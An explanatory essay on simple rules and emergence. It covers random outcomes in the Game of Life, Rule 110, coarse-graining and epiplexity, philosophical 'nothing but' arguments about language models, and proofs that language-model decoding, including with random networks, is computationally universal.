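The Game of Life is one of 2^18 = 262,144 rules that count live neighbours in the same way. Cornu and Hilhorst (2018) explain in *Density decay and growth of correlations in the Game of Life* that Conway chose it because he wanted a rule close to the border between those under which small patterns typically grow to fill the grid and those under which they don't. *Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Conway's Game of Life in the Entropy–Complexity Plane* (Astore, Frery and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 comparison of Life with 100 others picked at random from these rules, which found that Life was unusually sensitive to its starting pattern.

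Even under this carefully chosen rule, a random start leads to little lasting activity. Cornu and Hilhorst used square grids with joined edges, up to 512 cells on a side, and gave each cell a 30% chance of starting live. Activity gradually died down until about 2.87% of the cells were live. By step 20,000, virtually every run on the largest grid had settled into stationary objects and small oscillators. Simulations that begin with anything from about 15% to 75% of the cells live end at the same density.

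A bigger grid doesn't keep the activity going for much longer. For large grids, Cornu and Hilhorst estimate the most common settling time as

t = 2τ ln L + τ ln(Aτ),

where L is the length of a side, τ is about 1,800 steps and A is about 5.2 × 10⁻⁸. For L = 512 this gives roughly 5,800 steps. Doubling the side quadruples the number of cells but adds only 2τ ln 2, or about 2,500 steps.

Most of the objects left over are two to five cells across and belong to a dozen or so types. By March 2025, Catagolue (2025), an online census by enthusiasts, had collected the results of 319 trillion random starts, each a patch of 16 by 16 cells. These produced about 7 quadrillion objects, or 22 per start, of 542,283 different types. Very few of the types ever have more than 50 live cells.

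The common types are extremely common. LifeWiki's *OCA:HighLife/List of common still lifes* compares Life with HighLife, a rule that also lets a dead cell with six live neighbours become live. Its figures imply that about 49% of the stationary objects in Life are blocks, 26% are beehives (rings of six cells) and 8% are loaves (rings of seven). The oscillators are even less varied, as these figures from LifeWiki's *List of common oscillators* show:

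| Oscillator | Period | Share of all oscillators found |
|---|---|---|
| Blinker | 2 | 99% |
| Toad | 2 | 1 in 132 |
| Beacon | 2 | 1 in 423 |
| Pulsar | 3 | 1 in 4,110 |
| Pentadecathlon | 15 | 1 in 380,000 |
| Queen bee shuttle (two versions together) | 30 | 1 in 160 million |

The last row matters because the queen bee is the main component of Gosper's glider gun, and computers built in Life need such guns. The parts for a computer can arise by chance, but one of the most important parts is very rare, and a computer needs a great many parts in exactly the right places.

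Rendell's universal machine fills a rectangle of about 160 million cells. If every cell in a patch of that size is live or dead with equal probability, the chance that the patch matches the machine exactly is 1 in 2^160,553,880, a number with about 48 million digits. Small variations would also work, and someone might find a much smaller computer, but even with plausible allowances for both, a computer is unlikely to appear by chance on any grid that people could run. An infinite random grid would almost certainly contain the machine somewhere, along with every other finite pattern, including all the broken versions of the machine.

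### One changed cell

A computer that appeared by chance would then have to survive its surroundings, and designed patterns in Life are fragile. Here is what happens to a glider if someone removes its top cell:

```
damaged   step 1    step 2    step 3
. . . .   . . . .   . . . .   . . . .
. . # .   . . # .   . # # .   . # # .
# # # .   . # # .   . # # .   # . . #
. . . .   . # . .   . # # .   . # # .
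```

After three steps the glider has become a beehive, which does not move. In a stream of signals, the slot that should have carried a 1 is now empty, and the beehive is in the path of the gliders behind. The next one arrives 30 steps later and crashes into it, and the debris may spread to other parts of the machine. Foundalis, in *Wolfram's Principle of Computational Equivalence*, remarks that changing any single cell of a designed computer in Life usually results in chaos. Some changes are harmless, such as an extra live cell in an empty region, which dies at the next step.

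Random debris has little organisation to lose. If a stray glider turns one block into two blinkers, the result is still typical debris. But most changes to the arrangement of a designed machine stop it from doing its task.

Engineers in the Game of Life have looked for ways to protect their machines by clearing the debris around them. Dave Greene, who completed the pattern that copies all of itself, discussed their progress in a comment on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. By October 2021, he thought a working cleaner was much more likely than a year earlier, but it was not entirely proven and would not be foolproof.

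### Tests of open-ended behaviour

Living things have kept producing new kinds of organism for billions of years. Enthusiasts sometimes suggest that Life or Rule 110 would do something similar if left running, which would make them open-ended. A system can run forever and never repeat without being open-ended.

Adams, Zenil and colleagues (2017) propose a formal test in *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation*. They compare a small system that interacts with its surroundings with an isolated system of the same size. Like any finite grid with a fixed rule, an isolated row of w cells must eventually repeat, and it does so within 2^w steps (1,024 for a row of ten). The interacting system is open-ended if it meets two conditions:

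- It goes on without repeating for longer than the isolated system could.
- It passes through a sequence of states that no isolated system of its size could produce.

Rule 110 on a finite ring and Life on a finite grid both fail this test, because each is an isolated system with a fixed rule, which is the definition's baseline.

A small part of a larger grid can meet the definition, but too easily. One Life pattern releases a small moving object whenever it reaches a prime number, and a window where these objects exit can serve as the small system. The gaps between primes never settle into a cycle, so the window's contents don't either, and no isolated patch of that size could behave this way. The window therefore meets both conditions, even though only the same kind of object ever passes through it, at irregular times. The definition requires novelty in the sense of not repeating, but it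 doesn't require anything to become more complex.

Life from a random start on a finite grid does not meet the stricter standard of growing complexity, as we would expect from the censuses and simulations. On an unlimited grid, someone could in principle program a machine like Goucher's computer-constructor to build an endless series of increasingly complicated objects. Life's rule therefore permits open-ended behaviour, but a designer would have to supply the program for such a machine. Nobody has shown whether open-ended behaviour also arises from random starts on an unlimited grid.

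A different kind of system provides better evidence that something lifelike can arise without a designer. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) filled a computer's memory with 131,072 random programs, each 64 bytes long, in a version of Brainfuck, a minimal programming language. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values were instructions, so most of each program did nothing. The computer repeatedly picked two programs at random, joined them end to end, ran the result, and separated the halves. Programs could overwrite themselves and each other while they ran, but nothing in the set-up rewarded copying.

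Self-copying programs appeared and took over within 16,000 rounds in about 40% of runs. The standard set-up changed a small fraction of bytes at random, but self-copying programs also arose without these mutations. After taking over, the programs competed and changed, and the researchers saw increasingly complex behaviour. The runs were finite, so they can't show that complexity would keep growing without limit.

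The result also depended on the language. Self-copying programs arose in several other languages, including the machine code of the Z80, a processor in early home computers. They did not arise in SUBLEQ, a language whose only instruction subtracts one number from another and jumps if the result is zero or less. SUBLEQ is universal, and the researchers wrote a self-copying program in it by hand, but their random soups never produced one. Universality therefore doesn't guarantee that self-copying programs will appear in a reasonable time.

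### Wolfram's principle and Kurzweil's objection

Wolfram credits simple rules with doing much more by themselves. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), he proposed the Principle of Computational Equivalence, which holds that almost all processes that are not obviously simple amount to "computations of equivalent sophistication". If this is right, a class IV automaton is doing something as sophisticated as a brain. Wolfram extended the principle to simple starting patterns, arguing that even from a very simple start, a system will often produce blocks of cells that correspond to essentially every possible starting pattern. Any given program would then eventually run somewhere inside the pattern.

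Foundalis tested this on Rule 110 by running random starts of 100, 200 or 300 cells on a white background and recording when the gliders stopped colliding. After that point, the remaining gliders move apart or in parallel, and anyone can work out the rest of the pattern. The collisions stopped in all 236 runs, though a few runs took over ten thousand steps. For the most common type of pattern, the unpredictable part lasted an average of 1,547 steps from 100-cell starts and 2,818 steps from 300-cell starts.

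These starting patterns are short, and Cook's proof uses an infinite repeating background, so the experiment gives little evidence about what Rule 110 does in other conditions. Foundalis also wrongly concludes that such runs could carry out every computation that is certain to finish, because a machine with a fixed amount of memory supposedly can. Multiplying two numbers always finishes, but no fixed amount of memory is enough for numbers of every size.

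The 236 runs are still good evidence against the claim that a typical short start will eventually contain every program. A defender of the principle could call any run that becomes predictable "obviously simple" and therefore exempt, but then we couldn't tell in advance whether the principle covers a system, even one that looks as complicated as Rule 110 does in its first thousand steps.

The inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil raised a related objection in a 2002 review of the book. He accepted that Rule 110 produces surprising patterns but pointed out that their complexity stays at the same limited level. Even after trillions of steps, the rule would produce more streaks and triangles, but no insects, people or Chopin preludes. Kurzweil concluded that something else must explain organisms, and he proposed evolution, which repeatedly selects among designs.

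Wolfram's principle implies that the automaton and the insect are already equivalent as computations, and that the insect only seems more complex to us. Kurzweil answered that they are equivalent only in the sense that any two programs are, because the same computer could run both. A blank sheet of paper can hold any novel without being as interesting as one, so Kurzweil seems right to me about ordinary usage, if the question is what a system actually produces.

 

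A stronger reply to Kurzweil is that the limit comes from the starting patterns people have tried, not from the rule. Rule 110 can run any program, so with the right starting pattern it could simulate evolution, and the row would contain, in coded form, whatever the simulation produced. This shows that a simple rule doesn't prevent complexity. Kurzweil's observation about ordinary starting patterns still holds, and the runs in *Computational Life* support the idea that copying and competition make the difference.

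### Why famous examples give no rate

To measure how often simple rules yield a useful ability, someone has to define the ability and a set of systems, then check every system in the set or a random sample. Castronuovo and colleagues did this for 88 groups of rules, and *Computational Life* did it for random programs in a few languages. The famous examples were selected, and nobody keeps a list of the rules and patterns that failed. Conway searched for a rule with interesting behaviour, Wolfram picked out Rule 110 from 256 candidates, and people who build machines in the Game of Life publish the ones that work.

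Even a very rare example refutes the broad premise, but it gives no reason to expect the same ability in another simple system. For most rules and most starting patterns, the likely result is a few blocks and blinkers. That expectation applies only to systems picked at random. It would have been wrong for Rendell's multiplier, and it doesn't apply to a language model, whose weights come from long training.

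## When a higher-level description says something the rule does not

Philosophers also use the Game of Life against a slightly different "nothing but" claim, that a higher-level description adds nothing to a rule that determines what every part of a system does. It is easy to show that this is false for gliders, even though a glider is nothing but cells turning on and off and Conway's rule determines what each cell does. It is harder to say whether the claim is also false for language models, where it implies that talking about what a model knows adds nothing to "it multiplies matrices".

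### What talk of gliders buys

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) asked whether people really have beliefs or whether beliefs are a convenient fiction that neuroscience will eventually replace. He started with printed rectangles of 900 dots, each black or white. Listing the colour of every dot describes a rectangle exactly and takes 900 bits. If the dots form five black bars with a little noise, a shorter description will work, such as "ten black, ten white and so on, except for dots 57 and 88". If the dots are random, no exact description is shorter than the full list.

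Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a full list of the data, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. Giving one rectangle of data a short name such as "F" doesn't count as a shorter description, because a system with a name for every possible rectangle would need names as long as the list.

No cell in Life moves, but describing the grid in terms of gliders introduces objects that travel, keep their identity while they change shape, and vanish when they meet an eater. Working out cell by cell where a lone glider will be after 4,000 steps takes 25 × 4,000 = 100,000 updates, because the cells that could change at each step lie in a five-by-five patch around it. Someone who knows that gliders move one cell diagonally every four steps can divide 4,000 by 4 to find that it will have moved 1,000 cells diagonally.

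The shortcut fails if something, such as a stray block, gets in the glider's way, whereas updating every cell, including the block's, always gives the right result. Dennett thinks the saved computation is usually worth the risk of error, and points out that scientists accept the same trade-off whenever they use an idealised model.

His most striking example is a pattern in Life that plays chess against itself. Such a pattern must be possible because Life can carry out any computation. An observer who recognised what it was doing could predict the next burst of gliders by working out a good move for White, instead of following a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps. The observer could be wrong if the program plays badly or debris breaks the machine.

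However, Dennett's definition doesn't quite fit his example. The shortest description of everything that happens on a Life grid is often just the starting pattern and the rule, with no mention of gliders or chess. The higher-level descriptions save work, but the definition measures only the length of a message.

### Weak emergence

In Life, four steps are enough to show what a lone glider will do forever, but the five-cell R-pentomino is much harder to predict. In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) asks whether it keeps growing. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out is to run it until it settles.

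Bedau calls a large-scale property of a system weakly emergent if it can be derived from the small-scale rule and the outside conditions, such as the starting pattern, "but only by simulation". The word "weakly" distinguishes this from the older idea that a whole can have powers over its parts that the parts don't account for. Bedau finds that idea "uncomfortably like magic" and sees little sign that scientists need it. In Life, the rule determines every cell's state, so patterns have no such powers over their cells.

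Another of Bedau's examples is the property of producing, within 100 steps, a glider that survives for at least 12 steps. An empty grid obviously lacks this property and a lone glider has it, but someone has to run a random scatter of live cells to find out. Bedau illustrates two random starts. In one, a glider was emerging by step 26, while the other still had none at step 115. After enough runs, an observer can state a law giving the probability that a random start has the property. The rule implies this law, but people discover it by watching the runs. Cornu and Hilhorst's formula for how long a grid takes to settle is a more elaborate law of the same kind.

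Weak emergence is awkward for a critic who argues from a complete knowledge of the steps to a limit on the whole.

Philosophers disagree about whether weak emergence is a fact about the system or about us. Bedau argues that it is about the system, because even a being that could calculate at any speed would have to simulate the system, as no other derivation exists. According to *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, critics such as Wilson reply that a definition based on what can be derived is really about what can be known. The paper tries to give weak emergence a firmer basis.

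This dispute hardly matters for "nothing but" arguments, since the people making these inferences can use only the derivations available to them. A more practical difficulty is that showing a property is weakly emergent requires ruling out every shortcut. The undecidability of Life rules out a shortcut that works for all patterns, but someone might still find one for the R-pentomino.

### Simplifying before or after the run

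Anyone who wants a cheaper description than a full simulation has to leave something out, and it isn't obvious what can safely go. One natural idea is to keep only the proportion of live cells, p, and to treat each cell as live with that probability regardless of its neighbours. Under Conway's rule, the proportion at the next step would then be

28p³(1 − p)⁵(3 − p).

If p starts at 0.3 and someone applies this formula repeatedly, p settles at about 0.37. On real grids it falls to about 0.029. The calculation uses the correct rule but ignores how live cells clump together, which has a large effect in Life. Schmickl (2022), in *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence*, similarly reports that simple large-scale models of Life predicted well once they had been fitted to simulations, but a model built up from the cell rule failed.

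For automata in a single row, Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, used an exact test of whether a simplification is safe. Let F be one step of the detailed automaton and G one step of a simpler one. Let C be the coarse-graining, which replaces each block of cells with a single cell. The simplification is good if, for some fixed number of steps T and every starting row a,

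C(Fᵀ(a)) = G(C(a)).

Someone can run the detailed rule for T steps and then simplify the result, or simplify first and then run the simpler rule once. If the two results always match, they also match after any number of repetitions, so a person who cares only about the simplified picture never needs the detailed one. A coarse-graining that turns every block white would pass this test trivially, so Israeli and Goldenfeld exclude it.

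Their small worked case is Rule 128, under which a cell is black only if it and both its neighbours were black. Take the cells in pairs, and let the coarse cell be black (1) only if both cells in the pair are black. Here is a row of 12 cells with white cells on either side:

| | Detailed row | Coarse-grained row |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 01 11 11 11 10 11 | 0 1 1 1 0 1 |
| After one step | 00 11 11 11 00 00 | |
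| After two steps | 00 01 11 10 00 00 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 |

Applying Rule 128 once to the coarse starting row, 011101, also gives 001000. The results match for any starting row because both cells of a pair are black after two steps exactly when all six cells in that pair and the pairs on either side were black, which means three black coarse cells in a row. So T is 2 here, and the simpler rule G is Rule 128 again.

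C would fail if it made the coarse cell black whenever at least one cell in the pair was black. Then 11 11 11 and 01 01 01 would both become three black cells. Two steps later the middle pair would still be black in the first case but white in the second, so no rule for the coarse cells could give the correct result for both.

Israeli and Goldenfeld searched for coarse-grainings of all 256 elementary rules and found them for 240, including rules from all four of Wolfram's classes. The other 16 were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their partners under the left–right and black–white swaps. In their longer 2006 paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, they suspect that more computing power would make it possible to find coarse-grainings for these too.

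Rule 184, one of the simpler rules, is easy to interpret as a crude model of single-lane traffic. Each black cell is a car that moves right if the next cell is empty. Counting the cars in each pair of cells gives a three-colour automaton whose colours correspond roughly to empty road, flowing traffic and jams.

Rule 146 produces rows that look random, and Wolfram puts it in class III. But if a coarse cell is black only when three neighbouring cells are all black, the coarse row follows Rule 128, whose behaviour is very simple. This happens because, under Rule 146, three adjacent black cells can come only from five adjacent black cells one step earlier, and so from nine such cells three steps earlier. Solid black stretches therefore shrink at a steady rate, whatever happens around them. A small change elsewhere in the row can spread without limit through the detailed pattern and never alter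 the coarse one.

The figure of 240 is less impressive than it sounds, because some of the coarse-grainings are nearly useless. One of those for Rule 110 merges only two of the 64 possible six-cell blocks. Another uses the fact that Rule 110 never produces the sequence 01010, so a coarse cell that is black only for that sequence turns white at the first coarse step and stays white. This is a correct prediction about a universal automaton, but Israeli and Goldenfeld themselves call it trivial.

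Rule 146 is a better example, though nobody has proved that its details are unpredictable. Israeli and Goldenfeld show that a non-trivial case is possible by describing an automaton in which each cell carries a letter that follows Rule 110 and a digit that follows Rule 128. If we ignore the letters, the remaining pattern is predictable. The example is artificial, but it shows that a system with unpredictable details can be predictable at some scale.

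A description in terms of gliders would fail this test, because the equation has to hold for every starting row and gliders behave as expected only when nothing is in their way. Dennett's standard is looser, because he allows errors as long as the predictions are worth having.

### More to learn than the rule

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* puts the missing ingredient, work, into the definition. Suppose an observer wants to describe some data X using a program Q that assigns a probability to every possible outcome. The full description has two parts: the program, which is |Q| bits long, and the further bits needed to specify what actually happened, which average log₂(1/Q(X)). The observer can use only programs that finish within a time limit T, and chooses the one that minimises

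|Q| + the average of log₂(1/Q(X)).

The epiplexity of the data is the length of the best program. The length of the second part, which still looks random to this observer, is the time-bounded entropy. For a million coin tosses, the best program is very short ("each side has probability one half") and the second part is a million bits. For an endlessly repeated 01, both parts are tiny. Epiplexity is high only when a long program shortens the second part by more bits than the program itself contains.

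An observer with plenty of time can predict a Life grid with a short program that applies Conway's rule over and over. An observer without enough time for that does better with a catalogue of blocks, gliders and guns, their speeds, and what happens when they collide. A program that includes this catalogue is longer, so the observer with less computing power has more to learn, even though everything in the catalogue follows from the rule. The paper compares this to AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which learned chess by playing against itself. The rules of chess and the training procedure are short, but what AlphaZero learned takes up megabytes.

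Since nobody can search through every program, the researchers estimated epiplexity by training neural networks of the kind used in language models. A network's average error (its loss) falls during training. The area between the loss curve and its final level gives a rough estimate of how much structure the network has learned.

One experiment tested the networks on three equally short rules. Given a random row of 64 cells, the networks had to predict the row 48 steps later. With Rule 15, which produces a repeating pattern, the loss quickly reached its minimum. With Rule 30, the networks made no progress, so the output was effectively random to them. With Rule 54, which produces gliders, the loss kept falling slowly and the estimated epiplexity was high.

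A second experiment compared two ways of predicting Rule 54. One network predicted the final row directly, while the other first wrote out the rows in between. With little computing power, the direct network did better, and its estimated epiplexity rose as its budget grew. Past a certain budget, the step-by-step network did better, and the estimated epiplexity dropped sharply. The researchers think the step-by-step network had probably learned the short rule and was applying it.

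The measurement gives only the amount of structure, so the claim that the direct network had learned about gliders is an inference. The paper also proposes a formal definition of emergence. Two observers, one with much less time than the other, must find about the same amount of structure in a single step of the rule, but over many steps the difference in how much they find must grow without limit as the grid gets larger. The researchers have not proved that Life meets this definition, and Life was not among the systems in these two experiments. They expect the sudden drop to be unusual, and think more computing power will normally uncover more structure in natural data such as text.

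### Baseball, baking and next tokens

In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024), Grzankowski, Downes and Forber imagine two language models, one trained to answer questions about baseball and the other to give baking advice. The first can name the pitchers who threw no-hitters in the 1970s but is little help with whisking an egg. "It predicts the next token" is true of both models, so it can't explain the difference. In the same way, "its cells follow Conway's rule" doesn't explain why a glider gun emits gliders and a block does not.

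A critic could answer that the training data explains the difference. That explanation is good, but it goes beyond the "nothing but" slogan because it describes the models in terms of what they have learned about.

In the same paper, the three philosophers ask why anyone who wants the lowest-level description should stop at tokens, when underneath there is only arithmetic. They believe nobody is tempted to call a language model "just a number cruncher". Some people are, since "it's just matrix multiplication" is a familiar slogan, but the question is still a good one. Anyone who rejects "number cruncher" because developers trained the system on words has accepted that training can justify a higher-level description. Developers then train it further to answer questions and give advice, and by the same reasoning that training can justify describing it as doing those things.

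To explain why further training matters, the paper compares two household products. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but its makers redesigned it as a children's toy. WD-40 was designed to displace water. People also use it as a lubricant, but the company never changed the formula much for that purpose, so the philosophers conclude that it is still "just a water displacer". They argue that language models are like Play-Doh.

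This may be right about what a thing is for, but it has little bearing on what the thing can do. WD-40 will quieten a squeaky hinge whatever we decide its function is. The philosophers suggest that mere next-token predictors could hardly pose an existential threat, but that also depends on what the predictors can do. The baseball example is more useful because it concerns which questions a model will answer correctly.

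*Deflating Deflationism*, the 2025 paper discussed earlier, also examines the claim that "it just predicts the next token" makes talk of reasoning or belief unnecessary. Grzankowski and colleagues say such an argument works only if accepting the low-level explanation means rejecting the mental one, and the low-level explanation is the better of the two.

The higher-level description and the rule-level one often don't compete. Most people accept that an action can have one explanation in terms of neurons and another in terms of what the person wanted. Predicting what follows "2 + 2 =" is both a next-token task and arithmetic. According to the paper, though, the two descriptions do compete in some cases. If a model describes having conscious experiences, its training on human descriptions of such experiences may completely explain the output, with no experience behind it.

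Simplicity can settle which of two competing explanations is better only if they are otherwise equally good. Critics usually prefer the low-level explanation because it is simpler, but "it predicts tokens" fits any answer a model could give, right or wrong. Suppose a model passes a test about a character who doesn't know that someone has moved her marble. If it passed because it can keep track of what people believe, it should also pass other tests that require this. The higher-level explanation is better in this respect because those tests could show it to be false.

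### Does a useful description make beliefs real?

Someone playing against a chess program does well to assume that it wants to protect its queen, but few people conclude that the program really wants anything. The same could be true of language models, in which case predicting their behavior successfully by attributing beliefs to them would show only that talk of beliefs is convenient. Ned Block's imaginary machine, which answers from a store of prepared replies, makes this objection harder to dismiss, because attributing beliefs to it would predict its replies just as well.

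The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if matching structures in the head produce the pattern we see in behaviour. On that view, we would find out whether a language model has beliefs by looking inside it.

Dennett replies that behaviour can be orderly without a matching structure behind it. Birds' wings conform to the principles of aerodynamics, though nothing in a bird states those principles. He also argues that belief is a cause in the ordinary scientific sense if changing what people believe reliably changes what they do. A sign reading "Free Lunch" will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, where fewer people can read it, and what the sign leads people to believe predicts the size of the crowd much better than the colour of its letters does.

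This reply works better for people than for Block's machine, which Dennett's standard gives little reason to exclude. Grzankowski and colleagues acknowledge that on an undemanding account like Dennett's, even chess computers might count as having beliefs. They would let people attribute knowledge, beliefs and desires to language models by default, unless evidence counts against it, but they want more caution about consciousness. Evidence that a model was only looking up stored replies would presumably be enough to overturn the default.

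Dennett accepts that, on his view, two observers might describe the same person's beliefs differently, both predict well for years, and still disagree about an important decision. Each would treat their own failed predictions as noise, and he thinks there may be no further fact about which description gives the person's real beliefs. If that can happen with people, it could happen with language models too.

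Dennett doesn't think any description will do. Astrologers also see elaborate patterns in events, but he points out that nobody has ever got rich by betting on those patterns, only by selling them. By the same standard, "this model knows how to bake" is worth having as a description if it predicts the model's answers to new baking questions better than "it repeats recipes from its training data" does.

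## Universal computation in language models, trained and untrained

Whether "this model knows how to bake" is a good description depends on the particular model. Researchers have also asked more generally whether a language model can run any program, as Rule 110 can, and have proved that it can under certain conditions. They have also found that small networks with random weights can do the same, which makes the result much harder to use as evidence about what a model can do.

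### One pass through the network

A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, sends text through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, every position in the text gathers information from the positions before it and updates its own list of numbers. All the positions do this at once, so a longer text adds more parallel work but not more steps in a row.

This limits what a model can work out before it produces its next token. If five cups stand in a row and someone reads out a long list of swaps ("first and third, second and fifth"), anyone who wants to know the final order has to keep track of which of the 5! = 120 possible orders the cups are in after each swap. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, explain that a single pass can't do this kind of tracking for lists of every length, unless a widely held conjecture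 in complexity theory is false. They call transformers that answer immediately "far from Turing-complete".

More precisely, one pass can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Circuits of a fixed depth can solve these problems using AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, with the number of gates growing no faster than some power of the input's length. Predicting Rule 110 is probably not in TC⁰. It is P-complete, so if one pass could solve it for rows of every length, no polynomial-time problem would need a long sequence of steps. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, note that nobody has ruled this out, though experts don't expect it.

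Autoregressive decoding removes the limit, because the model can write down the order of the cups after each swap and read it back before dealing with the next one. How much this helps depends on how much the model may write:

| Tokens written before the answer, for an input of length n | What transformers can then compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most slightly more |
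| Proportional to n | Anything that a machine with a fixed number of states can, such as tracking the cups |
| A power of n, such as n³ | Exactly the problems that computers solve in polynomial time |
| No limit | Anything that a Turing machine can |

Unlike a Turing machine, which can overwrite its tape, a language model can't change the tokens it has already written. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe the usual way around this. At each step, the model writes a token that records which symbol the Turing machine would write and which way its head would move. To find the symbol under the head, the model adds up all the moves so far to get the head's position. It then looks back to the last time the head was there and reads the symbol recorded at that point.

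Transformers can solve more problems the more tokens they are allowed to write. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that transformers allowed about n^1.01 tokens can solve problems that no transformer can solve with about n. They proved the same for any larger budget and any small increase in the exponent. Their theorem, unlike the limits on a single pass, doesn't rest on an unproved conjecture.

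These proofs concern idealised transformers that can look back over a text of any length and whose arithmetic becomes slightly more precise as the text grows. Real models have a fixed context window and fixed precision. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* that a single transformer with fixed precision can't do arithmetic on inputs of every length, even if it writes out its steps. One reason is that these models mark each token's position with a rotation, and at fixed precision the rotations eventually repeat.

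### Lag systems

Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, work around a real model's fixed context window by letting the text grow outside the model and showing the model only a small piece at a time. The resulting procedure is almost identical to a Lag system, which Hao Wang described in 1963.

Lag systems are close relatives of the tag systems in Cook's proof. A tag system reads one symbol and deletes several, while a Lag system reads several and deletes one. At each step it does the following:

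1. It reads the first few symbols of a string.
2. It finds the rule for that combination and adds the rule's output to the end of the string.
3. It deletes the first symbol.

This example Lag system reads two symbols at a time. A star marks the position of a Turing machine's head. The system copies the first letter to the end, and the copy gets a star only if the second letter has one.

```
start     a  b  c* d
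step 1    b  c* d  a
step 2    c* d  a  b*
step 3    d  a  b* c
step 4    a  b* c  d
```

After four steps the letters are in their original order again, and the star has moved one place to the left. Moving it to the right is much harder, because the system has access to a letter's right-hand neighbour when copying it, but not its left-hand one. Schuurmans and colleagues send signals leftwards all the way round the string at two speeds, like the hands of a clock, until one reaches the right place from the other side.

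With a string of n symbols, one step of the Turing machine takes 2n Lag steps if the head moves left and n(n − 1)² + 3n if it moves right. For n = 100, a left move takes 200 Lag steps and a right move takes 980,400. At one call to the model per second, the right move would take more than 11 days.

Other constructions are faster. In *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers*, Li and Wang (2025) point out that earlier proofs for transformers of fixed size needed impractically long texts, because the number of tokens per simulated step grew with the Turing machine's memory. Their construction needs significantly fewer tokens per step.

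If every rule added exactly one symbol, the string would stay the same length and the machine would never get more memory. A few rules therefore add two symbols, which lengthens the tape when the head reaches its end. Schuurmans and colleagues applied their method to a small universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols. They got a universal Lag system with 2,027 rules over 262 symbols, in which only 16 rules add two symbols.

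### Gemini and Llama apply the rules

The researchers then tested whether Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model of the time, could apply these rules. They wrote each symbol as a pair of tokens and put the whole list of rules in the prompt. After some experimenting with the prompt, they got the model to give the correct output for all 2,027 combinations.

Checking a finite list is enough for a proof here. The researchers removed the randomness from the model's output, and at every step the model receives the same prompt followed by two symbols. They have therefore already checked every case that can occur, however long the computation runs.

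Google later retired the Gemini model, so nobody else could repeat the check. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) therefore used a version of Llama 4, whose weights Meta has published. The paper's Lag system comes from the same Turing machine but is slightly smaller, with 1,857 rules over 249 symbols. An automated search repeatedly revised the prompt based on the rules Llama 4 got wrong, until the model applied every rule correctly.

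In these tests, the model only has to find a pair of symbols in a list. Schuurmans and colleagues prove that a 4-gram model could do this too. A 4-gram model is a table that predicts the next word from the previous three, an old method that can fairly be called "autocomplete". Calling language models "glorified autocomplete" therefore doesn't show that they can't carry out some computation, because plain autocomplete is universal under the same decoding scheme. The tests also provide very little evidence about what Gemini or Llama can do that a table can't.

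### What has to surround the model

The string must be able to grow without limit, like the grid in Life, and the output must be free of errors. If each call had an independent one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, a single move to the right on a string of 100 symbols would fail about 62% of the time. Making the output deterministic solves this in principle, because a rule that works once will then work every time.

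Under the decoding scheme, the model reads two symbols at the front of the string, and its output is added to the far end, perhaps thousands of symbols away. A chatbot's output instead directly follows the text it has just read. A separate program supplies all the memory by storing the string. It also moves the window along and checks for a special token that shows when the model has finished its output, but it contains none of the rules.

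The choice of program makes an enormous difference, as Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, show by combining the same kind of fixed model with different ones:

- **Summaries.** If the program replaces old text with a summary whenever the window fills up, as some coding assistants do, the system has a fixed amount of memory. It can't even check whether two strings of any length are identical.
- **The Lag scheme with one output symbol.** The system has as much memory as the input takes up, so it can do a great deal more but is still not universal.
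- **The Lag scheme with one or two output symbols.** The system is universal, as Schuurmans and colleagues proved.
- **Running code.** If the program can run Python, the system is universal whatever the model is.

Cui and colleagues conclude that a system's computational power depends more on how its text is handled than on the transformer. Gemini was one component of a universal computer during the test, but it is not part of one in an ordinary chat. It is therefore misleading to say simply that Gemini is a universal computer.

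### Random networks and a learned codebook

Schuurmans and colleagues ended their 2024 paper by conjecturing that almost any language model is already universal when its weights are random, and that training on human text only makes its behaviour understandable to people. They called this conjecture extreme, and the 2026 paper tests it.

A random network can't follow a prompt, so Lewandowski and colleagues give it a codebook that assigns a vector (a list of numbers) to each symbol of the Lag system. To apply a rule, they feed the vectors for two symbols into the network and round its output to the nearest vector in the codebook. They leave the network's random weights unchanged and train only the codebook, using two additional networks, until the random network's output is correct for all 1,857 rules.

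They tried three kinds of network. The first used attention, the mechanism by which transformers gather information from earlier positions. The second was a recurrent network, which updates an internal state as it reads. The third adjusted some of its own weights as it read, starting from the same random values for each input. The smallest networks failed, but with vectors of 64 numbers, all three kinds succeeded in every run across 30 random starts. The researchers allowed up to 20,000 rounds of training, but some runs needed only about 1,000.

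Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that universality comes from the decoding process rather than from training. In their view, training improves "programmability", meaning how easily someone can find a prompt that makes the model carry out a given computation. A person can write instructions for Llama 4 in English, but has to construct a codebook to program a random network.

### Who does the work, the network or the codebook?

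The paper describes the random network as "completely untrained", but the codebook was trained on the same rules that the network then had to apply. A sceptic could reasonably suspect that the codebook contains the answers.

As a simpler example, suppose a frozen network outputs the larger of two input numbers. If 0 means "false" and 1 means "true" in the codebook, the output means "true" whenever at least one input is true, so the network computes OR. If the meanings are swapped, so that 0 means "true" and 1 means "false", the output is 0 only when both inputs are 0. The output then means "true" only when both inputs are true, so the same network computes AND.

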